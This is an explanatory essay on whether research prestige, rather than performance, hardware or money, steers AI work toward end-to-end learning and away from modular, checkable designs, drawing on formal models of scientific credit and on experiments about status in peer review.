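# How research prestige steers which AI architectures and safety approaches get built

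## The claim, its rivals and what would tell them apart

Research prestige is the standing that scientists and engineers earn from their peers and employers. It affects whom universities and companies hire and whose papers people read, and sociologists of science have long asked whether it also affects which problems researchers choose. The question matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because most of the field now works with one family of methods, deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on large amounts of data. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call this concentration a monoculture. They credit it with remarkable achievements but argue that it has kept the field from overcoming some old problems, such as the difficulty of explaining why an AI system did what it did.

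Some critics argue that prestige in universities and AI labs helps draw people toward end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one system to go from raw input to final output, and away from systems built from separate, checkable parts. They also argue that this shift makes AI more dangerous than it needs to be. In one version of the argument, hard problems and expensive computers attract people because they are easy-to-read signals of talent and wealth.

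Pursuing end-to-end learning for status could plausibly make AI systems less safe. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point out that when engineers let the network learn its own features instead of designing human-readable ones, people checking the system lose a stage they could understand. They add that better tools for explaining networks might make up some of the loss. But the claims about effort and safety are separate. Researchers might pursue end-to-end learning for status and still build safer machines, or they might neglect a safer design simply because it performs badly.

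### Three ways to stop for a pedestrian

Take a car on a city street. A woman steps off the curb thirty meters ahead, and the car has to stop.

A modular system consists of separate parts with defined jobs and interfaces, and engineers can inspect and test each part alone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical sequence for driving. A perception module takes the sensor data and reports a pedestrian's position and speed. A prediction module forecasts that she will enter the car's lane within the next several seconds. A planning module draws a path that ends short of her, and a control layer turns the path into brake commands. If the car fails to stop, an engineer can check the log to see whether the perception module failed to detect her or the prediction module predicted that she would stay on the curb. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close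 the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, says the main attraction of modular engineering is that people can test and fix one module independently, and replace it when a better one comes along.

The interfaces between modules are the weak points, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls them brittle. A perception team may work for months to raise a detection score that has little to do with good driving, since missing a pedestrian on the far sidewalk can lower the score as much as missing one in front of the bumper. The interfaces also discard information. If the perception module passes on only a box labeled "pedestrian", the planner cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone.

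End-to-end learning, in its narrowest form, removes those interfaces. One network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Engineers train it on recordings of human drivers, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the drivers' actions. Many of the recorded drivers brake for people, so the network learns to do the same, though nobody wrote a rule about pedestrians and no part of the network has to correspond to one. When this car fails to stop, engineers have no box to look for in the log, but they can add examples, retrain the network and test the whole car again.

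In a hybrid system, learned models work together with hand-written rules, planners or independent checkers. In a self-driving car, the network might propose a path while a separate program compares that path with laser range readings and brakes if something is in the way. The checker only has to detect correctly whether the path is blocked, which is far easier to test than driving well. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes hybrid driving designs as an attempt to combine the readable decisions of modular systems with the adaptability of learned ones.

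A driving system can be both modular and learned, because "modular" describes how engineers divide up the work and "learned" describes where the contents of a part come from. The perception module in a modular car, for example, may be a neural network. Many systems labeled "end-to-end", a term that Guan and colleagues call "overloaded", also keep structured stages inside. UniAD, a driving system that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, has distinct stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, and its designers organized all of them around the final plan. Waymo's robotaxis fit all three descriptions. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs readable objects, and a separate layer that checks the paths the model plans.

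Even the textbook successes of end-to-end learning contain hand-built parts. Roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that speech recognition engineers typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands before any learning starts.

A count of papers that call their method end-to-end would overstate how much checkability the field has given up, because it would include systems like UniAD, whose parts engineers can still inspect and test. For safety, being able to check the parts matters more than how much of the system is trained.

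### What prestige consists of

In universities, prestige shows up in hiring, papers at leading venues, citations and awards. Much of this depends on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a dataset and a score that researchers use to rank competing methods. A speech recognition benchmark, for example, might rank methods by how few words they get wrong when transcribing the same recordings. The best score so far is called the state of the art, and a public table of scores is a leaderboard. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major machine-learning venues. A high benchmark score can therefore help a researcher publish a paper and, through it, get a job.

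Some of those jobs are in AI labs. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, finds that companies typically want research scientists to have a doctorate and a strong record at top conferences, so university prestige carries over into the labs. Inside a lab, job titles are one marker of rank. Research engineers often do much the same work as research scientists, but the scientists may have higher rank or pay. *Research scientist vs. research engineer* mentions a candidate who chose a startup over a large company because the startup offered the scientist title. This single anecdote shows that a title can affect someone's choice of employer, but it doesn't show an effect on their choice of method.

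Computing budget is another marker of a team's standing. Graphics processors, the chips most AI models run on, cost over $30,000 each and are scarce even inside the companies that have the most of them. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says of computing power that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation." Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group, never got close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it. This could equally be a sign of the team's low standing or of a company putting its chips where it expected revenue.

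Labs also give credit, the recognition a researcher receives for a particular result, which in a lab is often a model launch. If most of that credit goes to the people who trained the model and little to the people who built the checks around it, the incentive would work the way the critics say. This is a conjecture, and it needs evidence.

Hybrid engineering has prestige of its own. Goldberg, who holds a named chair at Berkeley, published his case for it in *Science Robotics* and lists 29 places where he presented versions of it, including Stanford and Google. He also co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells robots built this way. A doctoral student who needs a first paper at a leading conference may find it harder to choose hybrid engineering.

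### The rival explanations

The obvious alternative explanation is that researchers moved to learned systems because those systems work better. This is the idea behind Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat hand-built knowledge. Brooks thinks that current humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands this way, but he concedes that in speech, image labeling and language the new methods "undeniably worked much better" than earlier ones. Goldberg expects end-to-end models to win eventually, but he disagrees about the timing. He calculates that at 2025 rates of data collection, robots would need 100,000 years to match the data behind a large language model. *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, an account of a 2025 debate among roboticists, quotes Russ Tedrake admitting that when you watch successful demonstrations every day, "you start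 believing in data." To an outside observer, a researcher persuaded by results looks the same as one following fashion.

The available hardware and software provide another explanation. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it was uniquely able to benefit from large datasets and faster computing. Other writers describe a hardware lottery, in which a method wins because it suits the machines of its day. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the enormous effort put into programming tools for neural networks, and the skills and intuitions that researchers have built up around them. Anyone developing a competing method for labeling images has to start without most of this, and would be at the same disadvantage even in a field where nobody cared about status.

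Money is another possible explanation. By Koch and Peterson's account, large technology firms have displaced government as the main outside influence on the field. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, notes that Amazon's cloud division was earning from AI at a rate of $15 billion a year, a figure its chief executive cited to defend roughly $200 billion in planned spending. Investors also favor some designs over others. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, recalls venture capitalists asking why he would bother when "everyone knows" that humanoids will take over most human jobs within two years. Those investors may themselves have been following a fashion, in which case status was shaping where the money went.

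### A test

These explanations are hard to separate because their causes tend to rise together. A top benchmark score measures performance and also helps a paper get published. In an interview with Goldman, Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said that the growing visibility of his team's Nemotron models inside the company had helped to unlock resources. He also said that colleagues had come to see the project as important to Nvidia's future. Visibility and business value rose over the same months, so the episode doesn't show which of them brought in the resources. Finding that prestigious methods attract a lot of effort is therefore weak evidence that prestige is the cause.

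Prestige counts as a separate cause only if research effort differs from what performance, hardware and money together predict, or if that effort shifts when only status changes.

Suppose that a modular car and an end-to-end car stop for pedestrians equally reliably, run on the same chips and sell equally well. If graduate students still prefer to work on the end-to-end design, the three rival explanations cannot account for it. Prestige might, but so might habit or the courses the students took. Such a departure from what the rivals predict would suggest that prestige matters, but it would not rule out causes that nobody measured.

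A change in status alone is better evidence, though clean cases are rare. An award may raise interest in a method because people learn from it that experts think the method is good, which is information about performance. The most useful cases are those in which status changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Even a change in job titles, which could alter status, may have a technical cause. Anthropic's *Join the team* says that the company gives research and engineering hires a single title because large models had already dissolved the boundary between the two kinds of work. If so, the technology caused the change in titles, and the change is weak evidence about whether status affects which technology gets built.

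| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Effort follows results, and swings back when a modular or hybrid system takes the lead | Researchers stay with end-to-end methods on tasks where those methods do worse |
| Hardware | Effort goes to whatever runs well on the chips and software at hand | Methods that suit the same chips equally well attract very different amounts of effort |
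| Money | Effort follows what investors and customers will pay for | The same tilt appears where nobody has anything to sell |
| Prestige | Effort moves when a prize, title or famous name changes and nothing else does | Status changes and effort stays where it was |

Testing the claim about safety requires a separate comparison that counts the harm each design does when the designs perform the same task about equally well. If their performance differed, one design could cause less harm only because it does less.

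Eight kinds of evidence bear on one or both parts of the claim:

- Formal models of scientific credit can show that status-seeking is able to distort the choice of problems, and under what assumptions, but they cannot show that it has done so in AI.
- Experiments and natural experiments on status come closest to changing standing while holding quality fixed, though a result from another science may not carry over.
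- The history of AI can show whether methods rose and fell with their reputations or with their results, their machines and their funding.
- Paper counts measure how concentrated the effort is, and audits of benchmarks check whether the gains that attracted it were real.
- Interviews and surveys record what researchers and engineers believe moves them, which may differ from what does.
- Self-driving cars put both designs on the same roads, so they offer the most direct comparison of safety.
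- Language-model systems can show whether separate checks still reduce harm when a large learned model does most of the work.
- The published record of AI safety research, meaning work intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, can show whether some approaches to safety earn more recognition than others.

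## How credit shapes the choice of problem: formal models

Scientists mostly give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A chemist who works out the structure of a molecule a week after a rival gets little or no credit, even if her work was just as good. Philosophers call this convention the priority rule. Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study how such rewards affect which problems scientists choose.

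Most of these models assume that scientists want only credit. Real scientists have other motives, but the assumption isolates the one that critics of AI research worry about. If scientists who care only about credit still spread themselves sensibly over the available problems, then the desire for credit alone cannot explain a monoculture.

### The case for the priority rule

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher of science Michael Strevens defends the priority rule, which rewards only the first to make a discovery. He starts from the fact that a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little. Once one lab has found the structure of DNA, society gains almost nothing when another lab finds it again. Rewarding only the first success therefore roughly matches the reward to the benefit to society. Strevens argues that in such cases the rule is especially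 good at dividing effort among competing research programs.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed how competition for credit can lead scientists to spread out across methods. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to succeed. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody tries guesswork. But if they want to win a prize, some will choose guesswork, because each chemist using a crowded method has only a small chance of being the winner.

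Kitcher supposed that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people n who use it, according to the formula p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method could have and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as more people join. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumed that at most one method can succeed, so the chance that any of them succeeds is the sum of their individual chances.

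Suppose 100 chemists are trying to find a molecule's structure, each using either X-rays or guesswork. A method's chance of success rises with the number of chemists using it, toward a limit p of 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork, at a rate k of 0.1. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of finding the structure. In this model, the desire for a prize keeps the chemists from all choosing the same method. They settle at 63 on X-rays and 37 on guesswork, because at that point nobody can improve her own odds by switching. This division gives the community a 79% chance, less than half a percentage point below the ideal division of 53 to 47.

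Kitcher also found conditions under which the pursuit of credit does not spread researchers across methods. Some methods achieve very little until enough people work on them. Suppose each method needs 25 people to reach its full chance of success, and the first few make slow progress. If all 100 chemists are using X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance at the prize. A chemist who switches to guesswork by herself has a chance of about 0.14%, so no one switches. If a lab of ten switches together, however, each member's chance is about 1.1%. Kitcher concluded that lab directors who can move whole groups may make a field more flexible.

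An AI design that needs its own software tools and trained engineers could get stuck in the same way. Fishman and Hancox-Li's account of the effort already put into tools for neural networks is consistent with this. If so, a small rise in the neglected design's prestige would not be enough, because researchers would still lack the tools and colleagues they need to work on it.

Kitcher and Strevens both assume that a first result is correct, so that nobody gains much from a second one. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) questions this assumption, citing evidence about how often findings replicate, and argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication. People who test other teams' AI systems may be discouraged in the same way, unless their colleagues treat finding a fault as a discovery in its own right.

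### Two researchers and two projects

Kitcher's chemists all want to solve the same problem. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, asked what happens when researchers choose among problems that differ in importance. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a Stanford course report, set out the basic version of the model:

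- Each project has an importance, which is what society gains if at least one person succeeds at it.
- Each researcher picks one project and has some probability of succeeding at it, independently of everyone else.
- The community's total is the expected importance of all the projects at which somebody succeeds.
- The credit for a project equals its importance, and everyone who succeeds at it gets an equal share.
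- The researchers are in equilibrium when none of them can expect more credit by switching alone.

On average, a researcher in a priority race also gets an equal share of the credit. If two people solve a problem and each is equally likely to have been first, each can expect half.

Suppose project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 6, and each of two researchers has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at whichever she picks. If both work on A, a researcher who succeeds gets 10 if the other fails and 5 if the other also succeeds, so her expected credit is 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 3.75. If she moved to B, she would work on it alone and expect 0.5 × 6 = 3, so both researchers stay on A. At least one of them succeeds 75% of the time, which gives the community an expected value of 7.5. If they split up, it could expect 5 from A and 3 from B, or 8 in total.

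The researchers crowd onto A because a newcomer there receives more than she contributes. One researcher on A gives the community an expected value of 5. A second raises that to 7.5, so she adds 2.5 but receives half the total, 3.75, and the extra 1.25 comes out of the first researcher's share.

The loss in this example is small. Kleinberg and Oren proved that in the basic model the best possible total is at most twice the equilibrium total. For two equally able researchers the worst possible ratio is 1.5, and the ratio in this example is about 1.07.

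That guarantee depends on the credit for each project matching its true worth. Suppose B is worth 12, perhaps because it would prevent accidents, but the field still credits it at 6 because it has low prestige. The researchers face the same credit as before, so both choose A, and the community gets 7.5 instead of the 11 it would get if they split. The guarantee fails if B is worth 120 and still credited at 6. Both would still choose A and produce 7.5, but working on B together would produce 90.

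Changing only the credit for B can fix this. A researcher working alone on B expects half its credit, so if that credit is above 7.5, she expects more than the 3.75 she gets on A, and she moves. Her colleague then has A to herself and expects 5. The colleague stays on A unless the credit for B rises above about 13.3, in which case both work on B.

| True worth of B | Credit for B | Where the two work | Community's total | Best possible total |
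|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Both on A | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | One on each | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | Both on A | 7.5 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | One on each | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | Both on B | 9 | 11 |

When B is worth 12, the field can credit it at anything between 7.5 and 13.3 and still get the best result, so prestige can be quite inaccurate without doing harm. Critics who say that AI researchers undervalue checkable designs would need to show that the error is large enough to change what people work on.

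The assumption that credit is shared equally may be too optimistic. Carmon and colleagues point out that when two groups publish the same result at about the same time, each keeps more than half the benefit, since later papers are likely to cite both. If each group gets full credit, a researcher on A expects 5 whatever her colleague does. Both researchers then stay on A until the credit for B passes 10, when they both switch. In a larger version, many researchers choose among an equal number of projects, each certain to succeed. One project is worth slightly more than the rest, so everyone works on it and the others go undone.

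Researchers also dislike being scooped, and Carmon and colleagues found that this can help. They added a penalty for each researcher whose project somebody else completes. With equally able researchers and a suitable penalty, the worst-case ratio fell from nearly 2 to below 1.5, because the penalty discourages researchers from joining crowded projects.

### Why unequal credit can help

Kleinberg and Oren report, as their main result, that two often-criticized features of scientific credit can each make a research community more productive. The first is that certain research questions get more credit than they seem to deserve. The second is the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognition to go to researchers who already have it.

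In the table's example of a project with too much credit, B is worth only 6 but is credited at 8. This raises the community's total from 7.5 to 8, because the extra credit moves one researcher to B from the crowd on A.

Favoring a researcher can have the same effect. Suppose one of the two is famous and gets all the credit whenever both succeed at the same project. She can expect 5 on A. The unknown researcher can expect only 2.5 on A, because she gets credit only when she succeeds and her famous colleague fails. She can expect 3 on B, so she chooses B, and the community gets its 8. The rule is unfair to her, but it gives her credit equal to what she would add to A, which removes the reason for crowding. The two would also split up if B were worth 12 and the field credited it at 6.

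In this version the unknown researcher takes the project with less credit. Society loses nothing because the two researchers are equally able. But if the famous researcher also had better students and more computers, the undervalued project would get the weaker team.

Wu (2023) showed in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* that collaborators on a risky project can be led to put in the efficient amount of effort, even when they cannot observe how hard the others are trying, if the person who makes the breakthrough receives a different payoff from the rest. Whether an AI lab wastes effort by giving a few people most of the credit for a model therefore depends on whether the credit draws people to the work that adds the most.

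Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) note in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which no adjustment of credit produces the best division of effort. They add that Kleinberg and Oren's model does not include time, so it cannot represent a decision about when to publish. In their own model, scientists choose between their everyday work and a race to solve one big problem. Entering the race has a fixed cost, and scientists with more skill, money and staff tend to solve the problem sooner.

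In one example, three linguists with resources of 10, 5 and 4 race to decode a Stone Age inscription. The prize is 20 and entry costs 4. In the most plausible outcome, the two with the most resources enter and the third stays out, because under the model's formula she would lose about 0.8 on average if she joined them.

Bergstrom and colleagues then let scientists in the model publish partial results. This can slow discovery, contrary to what people usually expect of openness, because some scientists take the credit for the easy stages and leave. They would have stayed to the end if credit had required a complete solution. A small gain on an AI benchmark is also a partial result, so leaderboards might have this effect on hard problems. Whether they do depends on how many people the partial credit attracts to those problems.

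In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen is also less optimistic than Kitcher. The scientists in his model weigh a project's impact against its chance of success and how quickly they can finish it. Rational scientists who maximize credit in this way do not form especially effective communities. Whether seeking credit leads scientists to divide research effort well therefore depends on the choices available to them in the model.

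### Settling too early without prestige

A field can settle on one method too soon even if nobody in it cares about credit. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a 2010 model, which he motivated with the history of peptic ulcers. Bacteriologists first proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

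In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods much as a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If all the scientists see each other's results, a few unlucky early results from the better method can lead them all to abandon it. They then stop producing the evidence that would correct the mistake.

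Zollman found two ways to keep misleading results from turning a whole field away from the better method. If scientists hear from only some of their colleagues, the results do not reach everyone at once. If they start with strong opinions, a few of them keep working on the unpopular method for a while. But when he combined limited communication with strong opinions, the scientists kept disagreeing indefinitely and never settled on the better method. He concluded that a field benefits from diversity that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

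*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested how far these results depend on the model's settings. Limited communication helps under some settings but not others, so it would be unwise to advise a real field to share less. The benefit of temporary diversity is more robust and appears across many models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of helping groups solve problems work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer.

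Copying others' successes can also reduce diversity. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location is a research approach and its height is the importance of what it would reveal. Unlike Kitcher's chemists, these scientists don't know the odds in advance. Those drawn to approaches others had already tried did worse than those who ignored their colleagues. Mavericks, who avoided approaches others had tried, did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a population of followers also made the followers more productive.

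In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin apply similar ideas to scientists who take advice from AI. They simulated communities of 100 research teams, each of which had to make 20 yes-or-no decisions about its methods. An AI tool could advise on ten of these decisions. It recommended the most successful team's choices on those ten to every team that asked, and a team adopted them if they improved its own results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times.

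The tool reduced the diversity of methods by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on how strongly the ten decisions interacted with the other ten. If the two groups of decisions were nearly independent, moderate use of the tool led to better methods in the end. If they interacted strongly, the leader's choices often didn't suit other teams' projects. Light use then brought little or no benefit, and heavy use left the community worse off. Teams that could explore most of the decisions alone often made quick gains with the tool but finished behind similar teams without it.

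Fazelpour and colleagues also tried having the tool pick at random from the top 10% of teams, but this still failed when the decisions interacted strongly. Advice fitted to each team's other choices worked much better, although the simulation assumed the tool could perfectly predict the effect of each small change.

Neither Zollman's model nor the 2026 simulation includes any reward for status, so a concentration like the one Koch and Peterson describe in AI could arise without such a reward.

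### Difficulty and expense as signals

Kleinberg and Oren's model takes the credit for each project as given. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on programming languages and verification, has proposed a reason why large learned systems might get too much credit. He argued in his newsletter *Structure and Guarantees* in 2026 that hard problems and expensive hardware attract effort partly because they are good signals.

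A signal in this sense is a display that takes resources and reveals a quality people cannot see directly. It works because someone without the quality would find it hard to fake. One of Chlipala's examples is the potlatch, a feast among Indigenous peoples of North America at which a leader gives away or destroys valuable goods. Only a wealthy leader can afford this, and guests take the wealth as evidence of good leadership.

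Chlipala sees a similar process in how engineers are hired. An applicant who has built an entirely new kind of system, starting with custom hardware, may be brilliant, but an employer will struggle to tell which parts of the work were difficult. An applicant who has done well on a standard AI problem is easier to judge. Ambitious engineers therefore have a reason to pick from a short list of recognized problems, and to prefer the hardest ones.

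Engineers also have less reason to make a problem easier. Chlipala suggests, for instance, arranging a robot's surroundings more regularly so it needs less computer vision. An engineer who does this may save her company a lot of money, but she has no impressive vision system to show her next employer.

The argument about hardware concerns companies. Graphics processors cost about as much as luxury watches, and a startup that buys many of them shows that it has found customers or investors. A data center is an even better display because people who know nothing about chips can tell it was expensive.

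In the two-project example, suppose that A and B are both worth 8, but A's reputation for difficulty raises its credit to 11. Both researchers choose A, where each expects about 4.1 in credit, compared with 4 on B. The community then expects a value of 6, instead of the 8 it would expect if they split up. If A's reputation added less than about 2.7 to its credit, one researcher would still choose B and the community would expect the full 8.

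Chlipala doesn't measure how large the effect is in AI. He doesn't compare how employers judge applicants who solved hard problems with how they judge those who avoided them, or show that companies buy more hardware than their products need. Costly systems may simply work better. Chlipala accepts that graphics processors suit deep learning very well, but says this "just helps hide the signaling motive". His argument is therefore consistent with both useful and wasteful spending, so spending alone cannot test it.

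It is also unclear why signaling would favor end-to-end learning. Chlipala says that programmers in his circles prefer languages such as Haskell and use them in needlessly abstract ways because they enjoy the puzzle. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, is difficult too. If employers could easily judge that work, the same desire to impress them might draw people toward checkable systems. Chlipala has a stake in such alternatives, since his startup, Nectry, combines structured software components with a language model.

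An experiment could test his idea more directly by having employers judge the same working product with and without information about how difficult it was to build and what hardware it needed. If signaling matters, they should rate the engineers behind a harder and costlier design more highly when they have that information, even though the product performs no better.

### What the models can establish

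Kleinberg and Oren's model shows that, under its assumptions, competition for credit can fail to send researchers where they are most useful. Kitcher's shows, under different assumptions, that such competition does not always herd researchers together. Which model better describes AI research depends on quantities that the models take as inputs.

The value of work that nobody has done is the hardest of these to measure. An observer who sees both researchers working on A cannot tell whether B is worth 6, which would mean the community is losing 0.5, or 12, which would mean it is losing 3.5.

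The chance of success matters just as much. Suppose B is worth 12 but a researcher working on it succeeds only 20% of the time. Splitting up would then give 5 from A and 2.4 from B, a total of 7.4, slightly less than the 7.5 that the community gets when both work on A. It is now best for both to work on A, even though B is more important and the field gives it too little credit. This example illustrates the performance explanation. Someone who thinks that AI researchers neglect modular systems has to show both that those systems would be valuable and that more work on them would be likely to succeed.

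## Experiments and natural experiments on status in science

Suppose a journal sends the same paper to two groups of reviewers, and only one group can see that a famous scientist wrote it. If that group gives the paper much better reviews, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else differs. Kleinberg and Oren's model takes the credit for each piece of work as given. Experiments like this can measure how far that credit departs from the work's quality.

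Experiments of this kind show clearly that status affects whose work gets attention. There is less evidence that status affects what researchers choose to build, and most of that evidence comes from biomedicine.

### Reviewers who can see the names

Peer reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. In 2017, the organizers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, used both systems at once. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*). Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group.

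Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. They then estimated how much a well-known name or institution changed the odds that a reviewer who could see it would recommend acceptance:

| What the reviewer could see | Share of papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| An author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 18% | 2.10 |
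| A famous author | 16% | 1.63 |
| A top-50 computer science university | 27% | 1.58 |

An author counted as famous if she had published at least 100 papers and had at least three accepted at earlier WSDM conferences. If a paper has a 30% chance of a positive review when reviewers don't know who wrote it, the multipliers imply a chance of about 41% when they see a famous author's name and about 47% when they see the name of one of the four companies.

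These estimates may be too high. Two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was only 0.38), so their average is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors' papers are better in ways that two blind reviews tend to miss, even a reviewer who ignored the names would seem to favor them. Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to read, and those who could see names asked for fewer papers (about 20 on average, against 25) and favored those from top universities and companies. The two groups may have read the same paper with different interests. Tomkins and colleagues note that the estimates could also be too low, because the paper files carried no names for either group.

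*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single paper to avoid the problem of measuring quality. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Because both men were authors, the journal could show reviewers either name without lying.

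The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The cleanest comparison involves those whose invitation named nobody and who saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript:

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

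Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the paper contained new information and that the data supported its conclusions, although every copy had the same contents.

In other versions of the experiment, the invitation itself named one of the authors. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were more lenient, which offset part of his disadvantage. The remaining gap between his results and those of the anonymous paper was not statistically significant.

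Huber and colleagues think reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work assumed this paper was good too. That may be a sensible guess when a reviewer is short of time, but it means an unknown author needs a better paper to get the same review. The experiment used only one paper. Few authors are as famous as Smith, so an ordinary difference in reputation probably has a smaller effect.

Visible names do not always help the most prestigious authors. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could see the authors' names or reviewers who could not. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about as well either way, while those at middle-ranking institutions did better when their names were visible.

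In computer science, *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 conferences with 21,535 published articles. After allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation, it found that newcomers wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences chose their own review rules, so those that showed names may differ from those that hid them in other ways that affect newcomers.

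None of these studies compared technical methods. A famous advocate of modular systems would presumably enjoy the same advantage as a famous advocate of end-to-end learning, so reviewers' respect for names would favor end-to-end work only if the best-known people and companies were more likely to do it. Large technology firms may well be more likely to do it, and their names had the largest estimated effect at WSDM, but the trial did not record which methods their papers used.

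### Testing the Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of advantage in 1968 and named it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. He illustrated it with the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Someone who would have taken a 41st seat may be as good as the members but lacks the prestige of membership.

Merton saw two ways in which prestige could lead to more recognition. People may think more highly of a scientist's work because she wrote it. She may also attract better students and more money, and then do better work. To separate the two, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied what happened to scientists' old papers after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a foundation that supports leading biomedical researchers in the United States, appointed those scientists. The appointment is a major honor and brings a large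 research budget, but the money cannot improve a paper that is already in print.

They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won a less prestigious early-career prize. The two papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had about the same number of authors, and had attracted citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 papers, a little under half of those they started with.

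The appointment made little difference to most of these papers. The clearest gain was for papers from the year before it, which received 24 more citations than their matches over the next ten years. The average matched paper had 68 citations in all, so this gain would move a typical paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. Azoulay and colleagues call the gain relatively small but meaningful.

A less careful comparison would have given a larger estimate. On papers written after the appointment, HHMI investigators had a clear lead in citations over scientists matched by past success. Requiring the paired papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that lead. If a famous AI lab's papers get more citations than others, much of the difference may likewise come from better work or bigger budgets.

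The honor mattered more when readers had reason to be unsure how good a paper was. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and was concentrated among papers that covered newer subjects or drew on distant fields. Younger and less eminent scientists also gained more.

If AI researchers behave the same way, status should matter less when a trusted benchmark shows which method works better, and more for qualities that are hard to score. Those may include how easily an engineer can find the cause of a failure. This would fit the critics' argument, but citations to old biomedical papers are only indirect evidence for it. They also don't show that any scientist changed her own research because a colleague had won an honor.

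### What happens when a star dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still doing research shortly before they died.

A program that groups papers by subject identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had worked. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 31,142 subfields in which similar stars were still alive. After a star's death, the number of papers by her former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase made up for the decline.

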